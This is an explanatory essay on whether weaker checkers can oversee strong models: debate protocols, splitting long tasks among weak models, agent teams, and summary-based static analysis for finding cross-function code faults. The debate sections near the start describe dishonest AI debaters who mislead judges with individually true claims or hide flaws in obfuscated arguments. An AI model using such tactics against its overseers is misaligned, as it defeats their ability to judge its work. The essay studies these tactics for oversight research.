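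Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose an error in it, so the argument must be either short or robust enough to fail only if many steps are wrong. A judge who can check every step doesn't need a debate, because each side can write out its full argument. Weaker models may make it practical to check all the steps of a 1,000-step argument, but only if they rarely raise false alarms.

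A strong model may also reach correct conclusions that it cannot explain in small steps. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably confident in an answer because of long experience, yet unable to write an argument that a layperson could check in a reasonable time. A strong model might similarly judge a design to be unsafe long before a chain of simple questions would establish it.

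An earlier problem in the same experiments is more like an interaction fault. Dishonest debaters made claims that were individually correct but misleading together, so their opponents had no false claim to attack. Barnes and Christiano therefore added to each round the question of which answer the sub-answers better support. This lets the honest debater challenge the inference from the parts to the whole, but somebody still has to judge that inference with all the relevant parts in view.

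### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, is called Alice, and the other, the estimator, is called Bob. After Alice has answered the main question and Bob has estimated the probability that the answer is yes, they proceed as follows:

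1. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
3. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. Alice splits that sub-claim further, and Bob gives probabilities for the new pieces. These imply a new probability for the sub-claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains by the size of the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses by that amount.
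5. They continue in this way until a sub-claim is simple enough for a person to judge, and the person's judgement then replaces Bob's new figure.

Suppose that one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. He has then correctly rejected the main claim without locating the error. Alice will probably pick a true sub-claim, for which Bob's figure is only ten percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw among ten smaller claims in the next round, his figure will typically be off by only one point, so she can't earn much from a flaw that she can't find herself.

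Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can secure a certain minimum average reward whatever Bob does, provided she can answer every sub-claim correctly and her split is "stable". They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can limit her average reward to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. An Alice who is right 60% of the time can therefore expect at most about 60% of that minimum. Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice. The bound on how much more rises roughly eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a split, so the proof works only for splits into a few parts.

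Stability means that small errors about the sub-claims can cause only small errors about the main claim. If each sub-claim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, the main answer must change with a probability of at most ρε, where ρ (rho) is a fixed number. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug say it works, and the main claim is that a majority do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If a claim instead requires 99 sub-claims all to be true, one error overturns it, so ρ is 99. The first version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error that three of the authors later found and fixed.

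The protocol answers the objection that a dishonest AI can win by hiding a flaw. But it also rejects honest arguments that depend on every step being right, even if both debaters know the conclusion is true, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. Barnes pointed out in an online discussion of the paper that a judge can always avoid being fooled by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. Her original problem was how to recognise the honest ones, and she doesn't think the protocol solves the examples she and Christiano gave.

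Arguing that a program has a flaw can be much easier than arguing that it has none. The FFmpeg flaw takes only about three facts to demonstrate, so a strong model that has found it can easily convince a weak judge. The claim that a large program contains no such flaw is much harder to defend, because one bad connection between functions makes it false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice could support a claim about code with enough tests that her argument would hold up even if a few of them proved little. They explain that a stable argument is always possible when there is enough independent evidence, but how often such evidence exists is an open question. If FFmpeg decoded a thousand ordinary pictures correctly, that would be little evidence of how it handles a picture with only one size.

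The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also assumes that Bob can use the same abilities as Alice. One member of the team acknowledged in the discussion that Alice could hide things from Bob if she were a stronger or very different model. A weak trusted model therefore can't simply play Bob when Alice is a strong untrusted model.

### The price of a fragile argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) describes a protocol that gives Bob an easier job. Alice loses if he shows that her split is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with more important ones more likely to be picked, and the debate continues on that one. He has to understand how the sub-claims affect the conclusion, but he doesn't have to know which of them are true. This might suit a weaker checker better than prover-estimator debate does.

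If Alice falsely claims that a majority of 99 papers support her, and says that two-thirds of them do, at least a quarter of the papers she counts do not support her. Checking a random paper from her count therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her. If the splitting goes six levels deep and is equally robust at each level, the chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least one in 4,096. Several thousand debates would probably expose it, whereas checking every end point would take about 941 billion questions. The new guarantee also covers each individual question, while the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

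The saving disappears if every sub-claim has to be true. Suppose a program is safe only if all 1,000 of its connections are sound. Workers can check 1,000 connections, but if each check depends on 1,000 smaller ones, and each of those on 1,000 more, the total reaches a billion. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only access to human judgement is through asking questions. The proof confirms, within this model, the limit that Barnes and Christiano suspected.

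Using more structure than such questions reveal may be a way past the limit. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the two debaters with a single AI that proves its result to a checker. The method works if the computation is stable in the sense that it can tolerate a small share of wrong judgements. It also works if the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern, though human opinions seem unlikely to do so.

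*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the amount of a debate a judge must read grows at most logarithmically with the size of the computation in dispute, so making the computation a thousand times larger adds only a fixed amount to the bound on the judge's reading. This addresses the concern that people have too little time to judge long arguments, but the bound does not count the work the debaters must do to find the flaw.

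The theorems about prover-estimator debate and its successor assume a good split, so they don't address Wentworth's doubt that people or models can find one for most real problems.

Training may not produce good debaters even when a winning strategy exists. The proof for prover-estimator debate constructs Bob using a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run that procedure in practice. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who must learn from the judge's verdicts what counts as a good argument. In some cases, the paper shows, competing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

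A judge's errors can multiply a learner's mistakes. Lechner and colleagues constructed problems on which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes if the judge is wrong *k* times. For example, 50 wrong verdicts could lead to roughly 1,000 mistakes when *d* is 20. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, 50 wrong labels need not cause many more than 50 mistakes over a long enough run.

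This matters for schemes that would replace the human judge with a weak model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) examined whether debate can lead human and AI judges to the truth despite their prior beliefs. Debate helped the people correct their judgements but did not help the weaker models do so.

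## The view that it depends on how the parts interact

Splitting worked perfectly on the Towers of Hanoi and much less well on whole novels. On the third view, the way the parts interact explains both results. Splitting should work when only a few facts matter outside the part that contains them and the workers know to report those facts, and it should fail when there are many such facts or nobody can tell in advance which they are.

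Few people on either side would deny that the answer depends on how the parts interact. Predicting how much a particular split will reduce accuracy is harder. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to work it out.

### Three ways to lose accuracy

In their set-up, the system cuts a long text into chunks. Each worker, a language model, reads one chunk and writes a short report. A manager, their name for the aggregator, turns the reports into an answer. The system's fidelity is the score of that answer divided by the score of a perfect one, and it is the product of three fractions:

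system fidelity = task fidelity × aggregator fidelity × model fidelity

- Task fidelity is the score that the best possible aggregator would get from perfect reports, divided by the score of a perfect answer. The reports are perfect only within the format that the scheme allows, such as one number or a hundred words.
- Aggregator fidelity is the score that the actual aggregator would get from those perfect reports, divided by the score of the best possible aggregator.
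- Model fidelity is the score that the actual aggregator gets from the workers' actual reports, divided by the score it would get from perfect ones.

Suppose the three fractions are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90. The system's fidelity is then about 0.81, and perfect workers would raise it to about 0.90. Now suppose task fidelity is only 0.5, because half of the answers depend on details that don't fit in the reports. With the same workers and aggregator, the system's fidelity falls to about 0.43. Even flawless models would raise it only to 0.5, so going higher requires changing the split or the reports.

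Whether the aggregator can answer a question can depend on what the workers report. For example, one worker has the numbers 3, 8 and 20, another has 5, 9 and 12, and the question asks for the second-smallest number across both lists, which is 5. If each worker reports the second-smallest number in its own list, the aggregator receives only 8 and 9 and cannot find 5. It can find 5 if each worker instead reports its two smallest numbers, because it then receives 3, 8, 5 and 9. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a planner (a model that writes the instructions for the workers and the manager) found this second rule.

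The same applies to the FFmpeg flaw. A simple comparison would expose it if the workers reported the smallest count that one function needs and the smallest count that the other may pass on. But the planner could work out what the workers should report because the question specified what to look for. An instruction to find any fault in a program doesn't specify this.

Xu and colleagues compared the planner's instructions with plain ones that told each worker to solve the problem on its own chunk. The planner's instructions led to visibly better results in both finding numbers and answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers attribute this to better aggregation. By their own definitions, though, some of the gain on the number task should count as higher task fidelity, since even a perfect aggregator couldn't recover a needed number that a worker left out of its report. They acknowledge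 that they can't read the three fractions directly from the scores, so they infer what is going wrong from how the scores change with chunk size.

### When weak workers should overtake a strong reader

Weak workers have a chance against a strong model if the strong model gets confused by long texts. Xu and colleagues state this as a proposition about loss, the negative logarithm of fidelity. A loss of 0 means a perfect score, and a loss of 1 means a fidelity of about 37%. The proposition has two assumptions:

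1. The strong model's loss grows faster than the length of the input, so that its loss per token rises without limit.
2. The divided system reads chunks of a fixed size, and each chunk adds no more than a fixed amount of loss, including the loss from splitting and combining.

If both hold, the divided system always does better beyond some length. Suppose, with invented figures, that the divided system loses 0.02 for every thousand tokens, while the strong model loses 0.0002 times the square of the length in thousands of tokens. Their fidelities would then be as follows.

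| Length in tokens | Strong model, whole text | Weak models, parts |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 61% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 14% | 14% |
| 200,000 | 0.03% | 2% |

The weak workers outperform the strong model beyond 100,000 tokens, but at that length neither system is much use. A real divided system may lose far less than the second assumption permits. Still, the proposition guarantees only that the weak workers eventually outperform the strong model. It doesn't guarantee that they do well or give the length at which they overtake it.

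The second assumption may not hold for interaction faults. It requires the loss from splitting and combining to grow no faster than the text, but the number of possible interactions can grow much faster. If the number of functions in a program doubles, the number of pairs roughly quadruples. If an aggregator has to rule out a conflict in every pair, its mistakes may grow as fast as the number of pairs, and then the proposition no longer determines whether the weaker models or the strong model would do better.

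The first assumption can also fail over the lengths that matter in practice. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, made no errors when looking up a value in a list of pairs at every length up to 128,000 tokens. But when it had to find a number by its rank, its score stayed between 0.62 and 0.71 up to 32,000 tokens, then fell to 0.54 at 64,000 and 0.33 at 128,000.

### Six tasks on long texts

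Xu and colleagues tested the idea on six tasks, each with 128,000 tokens of input. In two, the models searched artificial lists for the value matching a given key or for, say, the third-largest number. The other four used English text, and the models summarised books, answered open questions, answered questions with four choices, and identified a character whose name the researchers had hidden in a dialogue script. A 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 always planned the work. One of the tested models then served as both worker and manager, so a weak model combined the results.

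The table compares how two of the weaker models score when working on parts and when working on the whole. Each score for working on parts is the best from seven chunk sizes, so it is slightly inflated.

| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole | GPT-4o mini, parts | Llama 70B, whole | Llama 70B, parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Find a number | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
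| Open questions | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Four-choice questions | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summaries | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Name the character | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

When they worked on parts, the weaker models also matched or beat GPT-4o. Llama 70B scored 0.57 at finding a number, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 with the whole list. Both got every lookup right. Xu and colleagues report that systems working on parts matched or beat the best model working on the whole input in every task except naming the character.

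However, these "weak" models may not have been weak at the pieces. On a list of 1,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini scored 0.71 at finding a number, compared with 0.67 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for Llama 70B. GPT-4o's advantage on this task was that it coped better with length, and splitting the list removed that advantage. Code review may also need a strong model's judgement on each function, which splitting does not provide. All the models date from 2024, and models that handle long texts better would move the crossover to longer inputs.

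Naming the character was the only task on which splitting didn't help at all. The clues are in how people talk to one another across the whole script. Llama 70B's score fell from 0.17 with 64,000-token chunks to 0.04 with 1,000-token chunks. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens made no difference, as one would expect if the related clues are far apart. Searching for relevant passages did worse than reading everything, scoring 0.10 to 0.14, presumably because the clues don't resemble the question.

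But both models did poorly on this task even when they could see the whole script. Llama's drop suggests that fine splitting does harm. Because the undivided score was only 0.18, the experiment can't show how far ahead a capable model reading the whole script would have stayed.

### How much the workers must tell one another

In that system, each worker sends one report and never hears back. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) studied how many messages different kinds of question require in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*. They divided an input of *N* items equally among *w* workers. Each worker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and can reason step by step and send short messages. Communication is the number of messages. Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain that must happen in sequence,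 which roughly determines how long the work takes.

Recall is the simplest of the three kinds of question. Each worker searches its own part of the input for a key, and the one that finds it reports the value. This takes one message and a fixed number of steps, however long the input is.

State tracking means following something through a series of changes, such as the position in a chess game. The simplest case is checking whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Four workers who split the string 11100100 get 11, 10, 01 and 00, and report even, odd, odd and even. Combining neighbouring reports gives odd and odd, and combining those gives even, which is right because the string has four ones. With 1,024 digits and 32 workers, this takes about 32 steps of reading and 5 of combining, instead of 1,024 steps in a row.

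The answer to this task depends on every digit, and no single part determines it. But the task can be divided almost perfectly, because each worker can reduce its part to one word without losing anything the others need. So a divided system can work even when the parts depend heavily on each other. It runs into trouble when a part has no short description that gives the other workers what they need.

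In *k*-hop reasoning, a question requires *k* lookups, each dependent on the last. To find the boss of George's friend, you first have to identify the friend. If different workers hold the two facts, the first answer has to reach the others before the second lookup can begin. The number of messages and the number of sequential steps both grow with *k*, and in the worst case extra workers don't shorten the job.

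| Kind of question | Depth grows with | Communication grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | nothing (constant) | nothing (constant) |
| State tracking | *N*/*w* + log *w* | *w* |
| *k*-hop reasoning | *k* | *k* |

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that no arrangement can work with fundamentally less communication, and that the depths are optimal up to a logarithmic term or factor. On this account, exposing the FFmpeg flaw should take only a few rounds of messages, even in a very large program, because it requires about three hops. A scheme that allows each worker one short report and no follow-up would probably miss the flaw, unless the report format happened to include the count. The theorem assumes a question that specifies every hop, so it doesn't account for the work of coming up with that question.

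These theorems concern what a transformer could compute if built for the purpose. They don't predict how often a trained model will get the answer right, and they don't compare weak models with strong ones, since all the workers have the same abilities. The paper also shows that a single worker can reproduce any team's computation with about the same total work, provided the material fits in its context. In this theory, a team may be faster or handle a longer input, but it can't solve any kind of problem that one worker with a large enough context couldn't.

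The researchers also tried the message-passing schemes on Meta's Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. They wrote the schemes by hand, so the models did not choose how to split the work. They compared the schemes with a majority vote among copies of the same model that each read the whole text. On recall, voting became less accurate as the text got longer, while the divided system's accuracy held steady. Message passing also did clearly better at counting 1s. It generally did better on *k*-hop questions too, by a wider margin as the number of hops increased. With only four hops, voting sometimes did better, probably because every round of messages is another chance to make a mistake.

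Voting kept the million-step Towers of Hanoi run free of errors, but it can't replace message passing. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that if each voter may reason only briefly, the number of voters needed to count the ones in a string correctly grows faster than any fixed power of the string's length. A team that passes messages can finish in about the same time with only one worker per digit.

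They also warn that if one manager has many workers, the workers' reports add up to another long text for the manager to read. They suggest combining the reports in stages, as in the example with four workers.

### Recursive language models

Program review may involve a harder case, in which any part could conflict with any other. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, included a test of this kind. Their system loads the whole input into a Python programming session, where the top-level model can't see it directly. The work then goes as follows:

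1. The top-level model learns how long the input is and sees a short piece of the beginning.
2. It writes code that searches the input, cuts it up and sends pieces to other models with questions about them.
3. The session stores the answers, and the model sees only shortened versions of what its code prints.
4. It writes more code to combine the answers, and repeats the process until it has a result.

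In the main experiments, GPT-5 did the splitting and combining, which included choosing the questions about each piece and interpreting the answers. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper and weaker model, answered those questions and did much of the reading.

Two of the tests, OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs, use a collection of short entries that a model has to classify by meaning. The answer to an OOLONG question depends on nearly every entry, and the answer to an OOLONG-Pairs question depends on nearly every pair. The table gives scores out of 100.

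| Arrangement | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads everything | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 writes code but calls no other model | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| GPT-5 also sends pieces to GPT-5-mini | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Same, with up to three levels of splitting | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The inputs for the pairs test were only 32,000 tokens long, well within GPT-5's limit of 272,000. Zhang and colleagues note that leading models can now reliably find one planted fact among more than a million tokens. The input length at which splitting starts to help therefore varies greatly with the task. The divided system could handle the large number of pairs because a model can classify the entries one at a time and ordinary code can then go through the combinations. In recorded runs, another model, Qwen3-Coder, used sub-calls to classify the entries line by line. Without sub-calls, it had to rely on keywords.

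Plain GPT-5's score of 0.1 makes the gain look larger than it is, because the model had to write out long lists of answers without tools, which is not how anyone would use a strong model to review a program. Letting GPT-5 write code raised the score to 43.9. Adding the weaker readers and letting them split their own pieces raised it further to 76.0, a gain measured on 20 questions. On the pairs test, a run with three levels cost $0.39 on average, compared with $0.16 for plain GPT-5 and $0.69 for GPT-5 with code alone.

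The weaker readers added much less on multiple-choice questions about code repositories, the test closest to reviewing a program. GPT-5 with code scored 58.0 on its own and between 58.0 and 66.0 with sub-calls. OpenCode, an ordinary coding assistant running on GPT-5 with the repository stored in a file, scored 64.0. Each of these questions depends on a fixed number of files, so a strong model that can open files may find and read them itself.

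Even a strong model had trouble finding a good split. Zhang and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, whose problems are made up of sub-problems that depend on one another. When the model could split the problems as it liked, its overall score rose from 38.7 to 50.6, but its score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 in mathematics and from 40.4 to 11.0 in computer science. Hints about how to split raised those two scores to 32.0 and 46.0, higher than without splitting. This supports John Wentworth's doubt that people or models can find the right split when they need it, and also shows how much a good split helps.

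An oversight scheme made up only of weak models depends on whether a weak model can take the top-level role. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, struggled in that role because it wasn't good enough at writing code. After the researchers trained it on about 1,000 recorded examples of a much larger model doing the job, its scores rose by a median of 28% and came close to those of plain GPT-5 on three tasks. The training focused on splitting and combining because they reasoned that answering a question about a piece requires only general ability.

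Maxim AI's *Breaking the Context Window* reports a more striking result from the same researchers. On OOLONG questions with 132,000 tokens of text, a recursive system based on GPT-5-mini scored 64.7, while GPT-5 scored 30.2 and GPT-5-mini 20.3 when given the whole text. The weaker model working on parts therefore more than doubled the stronger model's score, at about the same cost per question. The lead may depend on the version of the test, since the paper by Zhang and colleagues reports a score of 44.0 for plain GPT-5 at almost the same length.

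The advantage didn't carry over to a broader set of tasks. Lumelsky (2026, *minRLM*) ran the original software with GPT-5-mini on about a dozen tasks and scored 69.7%, compared with 69.5% for GPT-5-mini alone. Lumelsky's own version scored 72.7%. That version beat plain prompting by 30 percentage points with the stronger GPT-5.2, and by 22 points with the newer GPT-5.4-mini, partly because plain prompting did worse with that model than with GPT-5-mini. The method can help a weak model a great deal, but not reliably, and it may help a strong model more.

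*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, treats finding one fact in millions of tokens and auditing a large codebase as the same kind of task, in which the work is split up and the results are combined. The results on communication suggest that this is too simple. A worker that finds a possible fault may have to question the other workers before reporting it, while one that finds a fact only has to report it.

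### Teams of agents

An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps, such as a reviewer that opens files and runs tests. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, team and task. In one kind of team, the agents worked in isolation and the system simply joined their outputs. In the others, they worked under a coordinator, debated as equals, or did some of both. Each team had the same computing budget as the single agent. In the main tests, one model filled every role, so the differences in results reflect dividing the work.

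The average effect of using a team was close to zero across all the tasks, but the effect on individual tasks ranged from very good to very bad. On financial analysis, teams with a coordinator scored 0.631, 81% higher than single agents, which scored 0.349. Separate agents could study company filings, news and operations, and the coordinator needed only their conclusions. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, single agents scored 0.568, teams with a coordinator 0.282 and isolated agents 0.170. Crafting an object in the game takes a few steps in strict order. The teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the materials, though a single agent could do both almost at once.

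Every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent at fixing real software bugs. Single agents scored 0.522, teams with a coordinator 0.506 and isolated agents 0.444. Each combination covered only 20 bugs, so the difference between single agents and teams with a coordinator may be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the problems in a set. Weak models usually start lower, so they should have more to gain. The rule is rough, though. On a set of command-line tasks, single agents scored only 0.344, yet adding a coordinator made the result 19% worse. Their full statistical model, which includes many other features of the teams and tasks, explains little more than a third of the variation in scores on data not used to fit it.

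They also counted how often agents failed to use a fact or relationship that earlier work had established, an error directly relevant to faults between parts. Single agents made this error in 16% to 25% of cases, isolated agents in 24%, and teams with a coordinator in 8%. A coordinator that compares the workers' findings can therefore catch some of what isolated workers miss, at least when the findings include the relevant facts.

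A smaller experiment mixed strong and weak models on a web research task. Strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one, for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. With Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator with strong workers also beat an all-strong team, scoring 0.42 to 0.32. On average, though, mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than all-strong teams. Mixed teams that debated as equals scored about 2 points higher than all-strong ones, mostly because of their stronger members.

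This seems to conflict with the results for recursive language models, where a strong model did well with weak models doing the reading. The difficulty of the pieces probably explains the difference. GPT-5-mini could classify a short entry about as well as needed, while a research agent has to decide which documents to open and what to pass on. A worker that reads one function and has to notice what might matter to another function it can't see has a task more like the research agent's.

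## Whether summaries of parts reveal faults between them

A worker that reads a single function has to guess which facts about it will matter to someone reading another function. People who build static analysis tools, which check a program's code without running it, worked on this problem long before language models could read code. Some of these tools examine one function at a time and still find faults that cross many functions in programs of millions of lines. Their designers decide in advance which facts every report must contain, which removes the need to guess.

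### Working up the call graph

A call graph is a map of which functions call which. A summary is a short statement of what a function requires and what it does. A typical analysis combines them as follows:

1. It builds the call graph and starts with the functions that call no others.
2. It examines each function's code and produces a summary.
3. When it comes to a call, it uses the summary of the called function (the callee) in place of its code, and checks whether the caller meets the callee's requirements.
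4. If the caller can break a requirement, the tool reports a fault. If the answer depends on what the caller itself receives, the tool adds the requirement to the caller's own summary.
5. Where functions call one another in a circle, it repeats these steps until the summaries stop changing.

In the FFmpeg example, the summary of `dwt_decode53` would contain the requirement that the count is at least one. `ff_dwt_decode` doesn't ensure this, so its summary inherits the requirement for pictures in that variant of the format. The requirement moves up the call graph until it reaches the code that loads the image. There the count can be zero, and the tool reports the fault. With the patch, the summary of `ff_dwt_decode` no longer contains the requirement.

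The tool checks the bounds at every array access because its designer decided that array bounds matter. Nobody has to read two functions side by side or think to ask about the count. Relying on someone to think of that question was the weak point when a tree of workers had to find the flaw by asking each other questions.

### Matching each return to its call

A summary also has to distinguish between different calls to the same function. *Precise Interprocedural Dataflow Analysis via Graph Reachability* (Reps, Horwitz and Sagiv, 1995) showed how to do this exactly, and in reasonable time, for a large class of questions, such as whether a program might use a variable before giving it a value.

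In their example, the main program calls a procedure `P` while a shared variable `g` is unset. If its argument is positive, `P` reads a value into `g`, calls itself and then prints `g`. Otherwise it returns at once, so the first call may end with `g` still unset. An analysis that pools all the returns from `P` would therefore treat `g` as possibly unset after the inner call too, and warn that `P` may print an unset variable. But `P` always reads a value into `g` before it calls itself, so the warning is false.

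Reps and his co-authors avoid the mistake by turning the question into a search for paths:

1. For each point in the program, they draw one node for every fact of interest, such as "`g` may be unset", and one extra node that is always true.
2. Arrows join each fact before a statement to the facts it can lead to afterwards.
3. The search begins at the start of the main program. When it leaves a procedure, it must return to the call through which it entered.
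4. Once the search has found a way through a procedure, it adds a shortcut from the call to the point of return, which they call a summary edge.

The summary edges for `P` record that `g` may be unset on exit only if it was unset on entry. That rules out the false warning, because `g` has a value when the inner call begins.

They compared this method with a naive search that ignores which return belongs to which call. The table shows how many uses of possibly unset variables each search reported in four C programs.

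| Program | Lines of source | Matched returns | Any return |
|---|---|---|---|
| struct-beauty | 897 | 543 | 583 |
| C-parser | 1,224 | 11 | 127 |
| ratfor | 1,345 | 894 | 998 |
| twig | 2,388 | 767 | 775 |

The extra reports in the last column were all false alarms, since they relied on paths that no run of the program could take. They made up 116 of the 127 reports for C-parser, but the other programs gained much less from matching the returns. Matching took 1.3 to 3.4 times as long as the naive search.

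The method requires that the list of possible facts be finite and that each fact after a statement follow from a single fact before it, not from a combination. "The count may be zero" meets both conditions, so the method can handle the FFmpeg flaw. A failure that occurs only if a lock is free and a buffer is full is harder to handle because it depends on two facts together. An analyst can sometimes treat the pair as a single fact, but 100 facts make 4,950 pairs, and the bound on the running time rises with the cube of the number of facts.

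### Working out what a function needs

That search starts from the main program, so it needs a function's callers as well as the function itself. In *Compositional Shape Analysis by means of Bi-Abduction*, Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues (2011) wanted to summarise a function without its callers. They were checking that programs handle linked structures in memory safely, for example by never following a pointer to memory already released. Before their earlier tool could analyse a program, a person had to study the program for days or weeks to write down the conditions it relied on.

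Their solution uses abduction, which means inferring a missing assumption from what somebody is trying to prove. At each call, the tool solves

*A* ∗ *M* ⊢ *G* ∗ *F*

where *A* describes the memory the caller is known to have, and *G* describes what the callee requires. The tool has to find *M*, the part that is missing, and *F*, the part that the call leaves alone. The star means that the two descriptions cover separate areas of memory, and the symbol ⊢ means that the left side implies the right. Because the tool infers both *M* and *F*, the method is called bi-abduction.

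Suppose a procedure receives `y`, creates a one-item list `x`, and calls another procedure that requires `x` and `y` to be separate lists. The code that creates `x` shows that it is a list, but the tool has no such evidence for `y`, so it adds the requirement that `y` is a list to the calling procedure's summary. Some requirements inferred this way are wrong, so the tool analyses the procedure again, starting from the inferred requirements, and discards any that don't make the procedure safe.

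The summaries stay small because they describe only the memory that a procedure touches. In the Cyrus mail server, one procedure releases a list whose items each contain another list. It calls a second procedure to release each inner list, and that procedure's summary doesn't mention the outer list.

Calcagno and colleagues ran their tool on 13 open-source programs. On a version of the Linux kernel with about three million lines of code, it found at least one usable summary for 86,268 of 143,768 procedures, or 60%, in about two hours and 40 minutes on an ordinary computer. The share for the other programs was between 40% and 68%. The tool analysed each procedure separately, so a failure on one did not stop it from summarising others.

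A usable summary guarantees safety only if callers meet its requirements. The tool was also unreliable at identifying faults where it found no summary. It reported 84 possible memory leaks in Cyrus. The researchers judged 19 clearly real and 26 false, and could not easily determine whether the other 39 were real.

The researchers made a rough comparison between analysing parts and analysing the whole, using a Windows device driver. Their earlier tool had analysed the entire driver, with hand-written code that imitated its surroundings, and had proved a corrected version free of pointer errors. The new tool found summaries for all 121 procedures without that code. But one summary's requirements were so narrow that they excluded many of the procedure's possible paths, and the summary would not have fitted the driver's surroundings. On the other hand, the new summaries showed that the driver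 used certain lower-level drivers only in some circumstances, whereas a person would normally have required them in all. The researchers suggest analysing parts first, then using knowledge of the callers to sharpen the results where necessary.

### Infer and Zoncolan

In 2013, Facebook, now Meta, bought the start-up that grew out of this research and developed the start-up's tool, Infer. *Shared Abduction and Biabductive Loop Acceleration* (2025) reports that Meta has used Infer for several years to check large programs. The fullest account of the results is *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), by members of the team.

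Summaries can reveal a fault whose cause is several function calls away. Infer found one in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where a function called another function to obtain a date and used the result without checking that there was one. The called function could return null, meaning no result, but only because of something that happened several calls further down. The full explanation of the error had 61 steps, but Infer needed only the called function's summary, which listed null as a possible result. The team reported 15 faults to OpenSSL, including this one, and all were fixed.

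Facebook's developers fixed more than 100,000 issues that Infer flagged. The team examined fixes in 2017 for null pointers, security problems and data races (two threads using the same memory at once, with at least one writing to it), and more than half involved more than one procedure. A tool that checked each procedure alone would have missed those issues.

A second tool, Zoncolan, follows untrusted data, such as text a user has typed, through the code of Facebook's website. It analysed more than 100 million lines in under 30 minutes on a single 24-core server. It detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs Facebook found, more than either manual reviews or outside researchers paid to report bugs. People acted on about 80% of its reports.

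The team observed only about 11 bugs that Zoncolan should have caught but didn't. However, this count includes only the kinds of bug that Zoncolan looks for. Its designers began with a list of severe past bugs and asked how static analysis could have caught each one. The relevant bugs involved untrusted data reaching a sensitive part of the code, so the designers built summaries to track that. A new kind of bug would not count as a miss until an engineer had discovered it and added a rule for it.

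The team doesn't claim to know either tool's false-alarm rate, because the codebase changes too fast for anyone to judge every report. It instead measures how often developers respond, which depends heavily on timing. When Infer ran overnight and sent developers a list of issues, they fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false. When reports from the same analysis appeared as comments on new code during review, developers fixed more than 70% of the issues.

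### Faults that the summaries leave out

A designer has to leave information out to keep summaries short. For example, an analysis of untrusted data may record only that a function returns user text if it receives user text, not what the text contains. This is enough to find many security bugs, but not those that depend on specific text.

The tool that Calcagno and colleagues built failed in this way on a standard program that merges two sorted lists. The program may stop partway through one list because the values left in it are larger than any in the other. The tool's summaries describe the shape of lists but not their values, so it couldn't represent why the program stopped. It treated the end of that list as irrelevant, and all the requirements it proposed were unsafe. Its second pass discarded them, so the tool produced no summary.

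The same version of the tool would probably have missed the FFmpeg flaw. Its creators designed it for pointers and linked structures, and it treated array accesses imprecisely. It was good at passing requirements from callee to caller, but the requirement here, that the count must be at least one or the array access fails, was not one its summaries tracked well.

**Indirect calls.** A call graph may also be incomplete because many programs choose which function to call while running, by following a pointer to code or checking an object's type. Zoncolan considers every function such a call could reach, which avoids missing a path but includes paths that never occur. Calcagno and colleagues instead treated a call through a pointer as a call to an unknown procedure that uses different memory from the caller. This keeps the summary simple, but the analysis can miss a fault if the procedure and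 caller share memory.

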